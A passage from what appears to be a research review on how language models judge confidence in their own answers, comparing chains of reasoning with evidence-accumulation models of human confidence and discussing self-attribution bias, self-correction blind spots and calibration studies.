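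Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model to rate it. This improved calibration, but we would expect that from almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's ratings. They didn't test whether it improved sensitivity, but other work suggests it might. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5's ratings separated working from failing code with an AUROC of 0.99 when the code appeared in a fresh user message, and 0.89 to 0.92 when it appeared as the model's own output.

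Across ten models, Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient when judging something they had just written, and showed very little leniency when the prompt only stated that they had written it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), labeling a text as the judge's own raised some scores and lowered others.

### Errors that models leave in their own text

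A model may know that an answer is wrong and still fail to correct it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical errors into either a user's message or a model's own response, then checked whether the model went on to reach the right answer. The errors ranged from trivial sums to mistakes in long mathematical solutions. The blind spot is

1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

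If a model recovers from 80 per cent of errors in the user's text and 28 per cent of the same errors in its own, its blind spot is 65 per cent. The average for 14 open-weight models that don't reason before answering was 64.5 per cent. This means that their success rate was about two-thirds lower when the error was in their own text, not that they missed 64.5 per cent of their errors.

The two conditions differ in more than who wrote the error. After a user's error, the model starts a new reply, which gives it an easy opportunity to object. After an error in its own text, it has to interrupt itself or stop. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate these effects and describes the result as an effect of conversational role rather than authorship.

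Training explains much of the result. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however". The median example in five ordinary training datasets contained none, while the medians in two large sets of reasoning examples were 30 and 170. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot, and training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent without any training.

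The 64.5 per cent figure also overstates what we could expect in normal use, because the errors in the main test weren't the models' own. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They may not have known the right answer for the rest.

### Should a model trust its own answer?

Kumaran and colleagues compare an AI's tendency to favor an answer it can see to the second-order model of confidence, in which a choice can replace evidence that has since been lost. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly suggest that the AI may treat its answer as good because it would have given a different one if that answer were bad.

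That inference can be reasonable. The models in the ownership study got between 58 and 83 per cent of the exam questions right, so an answer in the model's own turn would normally be a fairly good guide, whereas a user might type anything. The researchers made those answers less reliable than usual by attributing so many wrong ones to the model. A model that couldn't know this would be overconfident even if its reasoning was sound.

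This defence doesn't work for the 21-point rise in the advice experiment, where the visible answer really was Gemma's own. With its answer hidden, Gemma reached the same average confidence by processing the question again, so seeing the answer should have added little. Even an observer who had lost all the original evidence would remain calibrated if it knew how often its answers were right. Gemma's initial confidence roughly matched its accuracy of about 76 per cent, so the extra 21 points were overconfidence. A second-order observer who overestimated its own reliability would make the same mistake, so the second-order model might still describe what Gemma does, but it doesn't justify it.

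The test with another model's answer doesn't settle the question either. Kumaran and colleagues take it as evidence that a model is irrationally attached to its own answer, but the prompt gave the other model's accuracy as unknown, so a rational observer would also give that answer little weight.

The blind spot looks more like a habit learned in training than an inference about reliability. Khullar and colleagues' results also count against a simple inference from authorship, because a model that used authorship as evidence should respond when told who wrote the text. Researchers could test for such an inference directly by telling a model how accurate its previous answers had been, as they did for the adviser. If the model treats its answer as evidence, seeing that answer should raise its confidence more when its stated accuracy is 90 per cent than when it is 60 per cent, and not at all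 when it is 50 per cent.

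## Is a chain of reasoning like accumulating evidence?

A language model that is overconfident in an answer because it appears in its own turn may also be overconfident in its own reasoning. Many language models now write hundreds or thousands of words before they answer. In the drift-diffusion model, a person's confidence changes because new samples of evidence keep arriving. Whether a chain of reasoning works similarly depends on what each step adds.

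### Time, evidence and memory

A brain keeps working after a choice even if the person says nothing, whereas a transformer computes only while it processes tokens. It therefore makes no difference if a user waits an hour before asking how sure the model is. Some models store an evaluation of their answer just after giving it, but even that requires processing another token.

Later samples in the brain can also bring new information about the world, as when a person sees a second burst of moving dots. Without tools such as a search engine, a model's later tokens come only from the prompt, the weights and any random draws the software makes. If its training left it with the wrong population for a city, writing for longer won't give it new census data.

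More computation can still justify more confidence. Someone asked whether 391 is prime already has all the information they need, but they may not know the answer until they try dividing by 17. Their confidence should then change a great deal, even though they have learned nothing new about the world. Some steps in a chain of reasoning check something new, as trying another divisor does, while others only repeat an earlier check.

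People and transformers also differ in memory. People quickly forget the details of what they saw, while a transformer has access to the exact words of the question and its own reasoning for as long as they stay in its input. It can also answer the same question again with no memory of its first answer, which a person can't do.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, used this with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and 270 questions. They had the model answer each question ten times without written reasoning, used another model to group answers with the same meaning, and measured how widely the answers spread across the groups. This spread predicted, with an AUROC of 0.88, whether the most common answer was right. When the model gave a single answer without reasoning and rated its own confidence, the AUROC was only 0.56.

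### What ten samples are worth

Ten answers from one model all come from the same weights, so they are not independent. To see how much this matters, suppose the observer watching moving dots takes ten readings, each with σ = 1, and their average is +0.3. If the noise in each reading is independent, confidence in "right" should be 1/(1 + exp(−2 × 0.3 × 10)), or 0.998.

Now suppose the noise in any two readings has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because a flicker in the display affects them all. The number of independent readings that would be equally informative is

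n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of readings and ρ is the correlation. Ten readings are therefore worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, and confidence should be only 0.75. If the dots always have a strength of 1, an observer who counts the readings as ten independent ones will be more than 98 per cent confident on average but right only 91 per cent of the time.

Taking more readings hardly helps, because the formula's value can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand readings are worth less than two independent ones. At a correlation of 1, the observer is counting the same reading repeatedly.

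Figures in Mallappa's *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) show how strongly a model's attempts can depend on each other. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 16 chains of reasoning for each of 300 grade-school mathematics problems, and 86.2 per cent of the chains reached the right answer. If the errors had fallen at random, a majority vote would have been right on more than 99.9 per cent of the problems. It was right on only 91.0 per cent because the errors were concentrated on the same problems.

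Another reason the steps within one chain are dependent is that the model writes each step after reading the earlier ones. An early mistake can lead it to write later steps that are consistent with the mistake.

### Confidence before and after answering

If producing an answer is like gathering evidence, a model's confidence should predict whether it is right better after it answers than before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2027) compared confidence before and after answering in seven models. Each model first estimated its chance of solving a problem without trying to solve it, then answered the problem and estimated the probability that its answer was right. The table gives the AUROC of both estimates.

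| Model | Facts | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.77 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.53 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3 7B | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.53 → 0.58 | 0.62 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.64 → 0.70 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.65 |
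| Qwen3 32B | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.59 → 0.63 | 0.66 → 0.69 |

The later rating did better in 20 of the 21 comparisons, but the typical gain was only 0.03 or 0.04. The average gain was largest in mathematics, at 0.07, mainly because Claude's forecasts of which problems it would solve were no better than chance. Without Claude, the average gain in mathematics was 0.03, less than the gain for facts.

Some of the improvement may come from how the prompts were worded. The first prompt told the model to think about the number of steps and the ways it might fail, while the second asked only for a probability.

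Kale also trained probes on activations from the five open-weight models to predict whether an answer was right. The probes did better with activations from after the answer than from before it, with AUROCs of 0.76 against 0.70 for facts, 0.72 against 0.63 for logic, and 0.67 against 0.63 for mathematics.

Kale then trained a predictor to estimate the later probe's output from the earlier activations alone. Its AUROC was 0.73 for facts, 0.70 for logic and 0.65 for mathematics, which closed more than half of the gap between the earlier and later probes in each area. Much of the information that seemed to arrive with the answer was therefore already in the network before the answer began. By contrast, the noise in a second burst of dots can't be predicted from the first burst.

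### Two targets for training

Ratings before and after an answer also estimate different things. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60 per cent of its attempts. Half of its attempts go smoothly and are right 90 per cent of the time, and the other half become muddled and are right 30 per cent of the time. Its confidence should be 60 per cent before an attempt and either 90 or 30 per cent afterwards. The change reflects which kind of attempt it made, not new information about the problem.

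Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to give both ratings. They rewarded the first rating for matching the model's success rate over several attempts at the same problem, and the second for being close to 1 when that particular answer was right and close to 0 when it was wrong.

On mathematics problems like those used in training, the smaller model's second rating had a calibration error of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best result from training a single rating. For the larger model, the advantage was negligible (0.022 against 0.023), although the other method's ratings had an AUROC of only 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Finlay and colleagues used results on these same problems to choose which version of each model to report, so tests on other kinds of question are a fairer guide.

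In one such comparison, swapping the two targets raised calibration error on all three other sets of questions for both models. The larger model's error on graduate-level science questions rose from 0.025 to 0.143. But on the original mathematics problems, the smaller model was slightly better calibrated with the targets swapped. So the choice of target seems to matter most when the questions are unfamiliar.

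On the three other sets of questions, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of only 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by only 3.6 points when it was wrong.

### When the answer is settled

A person's choice has a visible moment, such as a keypress, but a model may settle on an answer well before writing it. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this early commitment in Qwen3 4B, using simple questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to write five lines and put its verdict in the last. After every token, the researchers compared the probability that the verdict would be "yes" with the probability that it would be "no".

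They counted the answer as settled once one verdict reached about 88 per cent, provided that the preference then held until the model gave that verdict. In three versions of the question about even sums, the answer settled on average 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict, which came after 41 to 54 tokens. Some gap is expected, because the working can determine the verdict before the model writes it.

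The model's preference settled further ahead of its verdict when it had to say whether one pair of numbers had a larger sum than another. The verdict came after about 37 tokens, and the preference had settled about 31 tokens before that, too early for the model to have written much working. It was right only 84 per cent of the time on this task. In eight of its wrong responses, its preference had settled on the wrong verdict an average of 19 tokens before it gave that verdict.

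This definition is applied after the response is finished, so it includes preferences that could have changed but happened not to. Zhang and colleagues could shift the preference in either direction by steering the activations, but this didn't reliably change the model's written answer. Still, if the preference has settled, the rest of the reasoning comes after the choice in the sense that matters for a post-decisional model of confidence, so a rating given right after the written answer may come long after the choice.

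Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found something similar in longer chains. They interrupted three reasoning models after each step, prompted them for an answer and measured their uncertainty about the words in that answer. Uncertainty stayed high until about 30 to 34 per cent of the way through the chain on easy problems and 52 to 56 per cent on hard ones, then fell sharply. In the model they describe most fully, fewer than 20 per cent of answers were right before the fall, compared with more than 60 per cent after it.

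The total evidence in a drift-diffusion model usually builds up gradually, whereas a sudden fall in uncertainty looks more like finding the key step in a proof. Part of the suddenness could come from the analysis, because Xu and colleagues lined up the chains at their steepest fall before averaging them, which makes any fall look sharper. But they report that individual chains also show a sudden fall.

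Models often kept writing long after their uncertainty had fallen, so the researchers built a monitor to stop them. At each step, the monitor adds up the evidence that uncertainty has fallen permanently, and it ends the chain when the total reaches a threshold. This works much like the accumulators in models of the brain, except that the monitor sits outside the language model. It cut token use by 11.1 per cent and averaged 63.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.8 and 58.7 per cent for two other stopping methods.

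### Rising confidence and the length of the chain

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, followed confidence along chains that led to right and wrong answers. Four open-weight models wrote 512 chains for each competition mathematics question. The researchers measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured a few possible next tokens over the rest, and compared the first tenth of each chain with the last. Confidence rose in chains that reached the right answer, and rose less or fell in the others.

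They used this difference to weight each chain's answer in a vote. Accuracy averaged 74.6 per cent over four models and four tests, compared with 69.2 per cent for a simple majority vote. The gain seems real but is hard to judge on any one test, since a test such as AIME 2025 has 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points.

We would expect the diverging paths if reasoning accumulated evidence, but Wang and colleagues suggest a different cause. During training, developers reward chains that reach the right answer. These chains differ in their steps but end with the same answer, so training strengthens the ending most. If they are right, training causes the rise in confidence towards the end, though the rise could still be a useful sign that the answer is correct.

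Other researchers pick out good chains using a related score, the lowest average confidence in any stretch of 2,048 tokens. Mallappa tested this score and found that it mostly measured the length of the chain.

| Score | AUROC, competition mathematics | AUROC, grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shorter chains ranked first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest average confidence, with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

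Dependence between samples again explains the result. A longer chain has more chances to reach a low point. Confidence drifts slowly, so neighbouring tokens have similar values, and averaging them removes much less noise than if they were independent. Averaging 2,048 independent values would make the noise about 45 times smaller, and the extra chances would hardly matter. In long chains on the competition problems, the lowest average fell by 0.74 between token 2,048 and token 6,144. It fell by only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which destroyed the slow drift.

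These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues measured the change from the start of a chain to its end, whereas Mallappa used a much smaller model and measured the lowest point. Wang and colleagues also split their chains into a shorter and a longer half, and their method kept its advantage in both. This controls for length only roughly, because lengths still vary within each half. The obvious next step is to remove length from the start-to-end score, as Mallappa did, and see how much remains.

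Mallappa also tried a monitor like Xu and colleagues' and found that it was no better than writing fewer chains. Mallappa's monitor measured confidence in each next token, while Xu and colleagues' measured uncertainty about the answer. Next-token confidence can be low because a sentence could be phrased several ways, even when there is no uncertainty about the answer.

### Does longer reasoning make a model overconfident?

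Podolak and Verma found that reasoning made stated confidence much more informative. They made DeepSeek R1 reason for a fixed number of tokens before answering, and added "Wait" whenever it would have stopped early. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.80, and its accuracy rose from 41 to 63 per cent.

The improvement did not depend on getting more answers right. On questions that only required recalling a fact, 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51 to 53 per cent. Podolak and Verma think reasoning reveals other answers the model might have given, much as asking it ten times does. In support of this, a second model given only the reasoning predicted errors almost as well as DeepSeek's own ratings did (0.84 against 0.85, with the longest chains).

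They conclude that the model has no hidden estimate of its confidence to report and must write out the alternatives first. That conclusion is too strong, because probes have found information about correctness in other models that had written no reasoning. A poor rating may mean only that the model is bad at putting that information into words. The second model's scores also had a correlation of only 0.57 with DeepSeek's ratings, so the two may have caught partly different errors.

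Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave models statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and had them guess the confidence level that experts had assigned to each one. The more tokens Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for reasoning, the more it overestimated the experts' confidence. Beyond a modest amount, extra reasoning barely improved its guesses or made them worse.

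This is a different kind of overconfidence. The models were estimating how sure the experts were about a statement, not rating confidence in their own guesses. A model could guess "very high" too often and still give those guesses suitably low confidence.

The two results would be compatible even if both studies had measured confidence in the model's own answers, because sensitivity can improve while calibration stays poor. After reasoning, DeepSeek's confidence averaged about 95 per cent for its right answers and 80 per cent for its wrong ones. Its overall average was about 89 per cent, but only 63 per cent of its answers were right, so its confidence was some 26 points too high.

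In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) also argue that reasoning can cause overconfidence. They suggest that a model commits to an early guess and then writes reasoning that supports it. This is plausible, but their experiment gives it little support. They used 47 trick questions and could score only 42 per cent of the responses. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between average confidence and accuracy shrank from 49 points without reasoning to about 25 with the most reasoning.

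Their calibration errors can't be right either. They report an error of 0.044 for answers given without reasoning, but calibration error can never be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which was 0.49.

The type of reasoning probably matters more than its length. A model can rightly come to doubt its first answer when its reasoning raises other possible answers, but reasoning that only elaborates on the first answer is like counting the same measurement many times. Token counts don't distinguish these cases, so studies that vary only the amount of reasoning could easily produce conflicting results.

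### Changes nobody should be able to predict

Researchers can use Bayesian statistics to test how a model updates its confidence without knowing the right answers. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of something but expects to be 86 per cent sure after thinking it over should already be 86 per cent sure. A rational person's expected future confidence should equal their current confidence, a condition mathematicians call the martingale property.

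Confidence can still rise on right answers and fall on wrong ones. Suppose 100 answers each start at 80 per cent confidence, and 80 of them are right. If confidence rises by 5 points on each right answer and falls by 20 on each wrong one, the average stays at 80 per cent.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. A separate model read each chain of reasoning and rated the belief expressed at the start and at the end, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

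change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

For a rational reasoner with well-calibrated starting beliefs, M should be close to zero. If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall. For example, with M at 0.2 and the constant at −0.1, a belief of 0.8 would end, on average, at 0.86 and a belief of 0.2 at 0.14.

He et al. tested models on forecasts of real events, debatable opinions from an online forum and decisions about whether to accept a conference paper. Positive scores were common across models, types of question and prompts, which means that reasoning tended to move the models' answers further in the direction they already leaned.

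Random mistakes in rating the starting belief can't explain this, because they would push M down. If the starting rating is too high, belief will seem to fall afterwards. A more serious concern is that a model may begin with cautious phrases and state its real view only at the end, which would make M positive even if the reasoning was sound. But higher scores also went with less accurate forecasts, which would be surprising if the models were only being cautious at first.

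The problem may not last for the whole chain. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), OLMo 3.1 32B produced a series of thoughts and answers to mathematics and science questions. Violations of the martingale property appeared mainly in the early steps, and the answers then became more stable.

### New evidence after the answer

The accumulation model applies much better when an AI system can use tools. Suppose an AI agent is 70 per cent confident that a program it wrote is correct, and then runs a test. Correct programs pass the test 95 per cent of the time and faulty ones 20 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass should raise the agent's confidence to 92 per cent and a failure should lower it to 13 per cent. The test result, like the second burst of dots, is new information about a choice the agent has already made.

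Tests can also depend on the answer they check. If the agent based both the program and the test on the same misreading of the task, faulty programs might pass 80 per cent of the time. A pass should then raise its confidence only from 70 to 73 per cent.

In a study by Lacombe and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the experts' confidence level for 48.7 per cent of statements by reasoning alone, and for 89.3 per cent when it could search the web. Extra reasoning never raised accuracy close to that level. But the IPCC reports print the confidence level at the end of each statement, so the model may have looked up the answer. The result is a good example of a model gaining new information, but not of it weighing several uncertain sources.

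A fair test of the accumulation model would have a language model answer a question, rate its confidence, receive some further text and then rate the same answer again. The further text would always be the same length but would come in four kinds:

- irrelevant text
- more of the model's own reasoning
- a new report from a source of known reliability
- a report that the model has already read

For a question with two possible answers, the accumulation model predicts exactly how much each report should change confidence. If a source that is right 80 per cent of the time agrees with the answer, the odds that the answer is right should increase fourfold. Confidence that starts at 60 per cent should rise to 86 per cent, and then to 96 per cent after a second independent report. Rereading the first report or reading the irrelevant text should not change confidence, and the order of the reports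 should not matter.

The value of the model's own reasoning in this test depends on whether the model works out anything new. Researchers could measure that value by checking whether the second rating separates right answers from wrong ones better than the first, or is merely higher. They would also need to check whether the first rating predicts the change in rating.

This test would be hard to run on people, who keep thinking and remembering while they wait for the next piece of evidence. Researchers can control exactly how many tokens a language model processes and what information those tokens contain, so they can measure the effects of more computation and more evidence separately.
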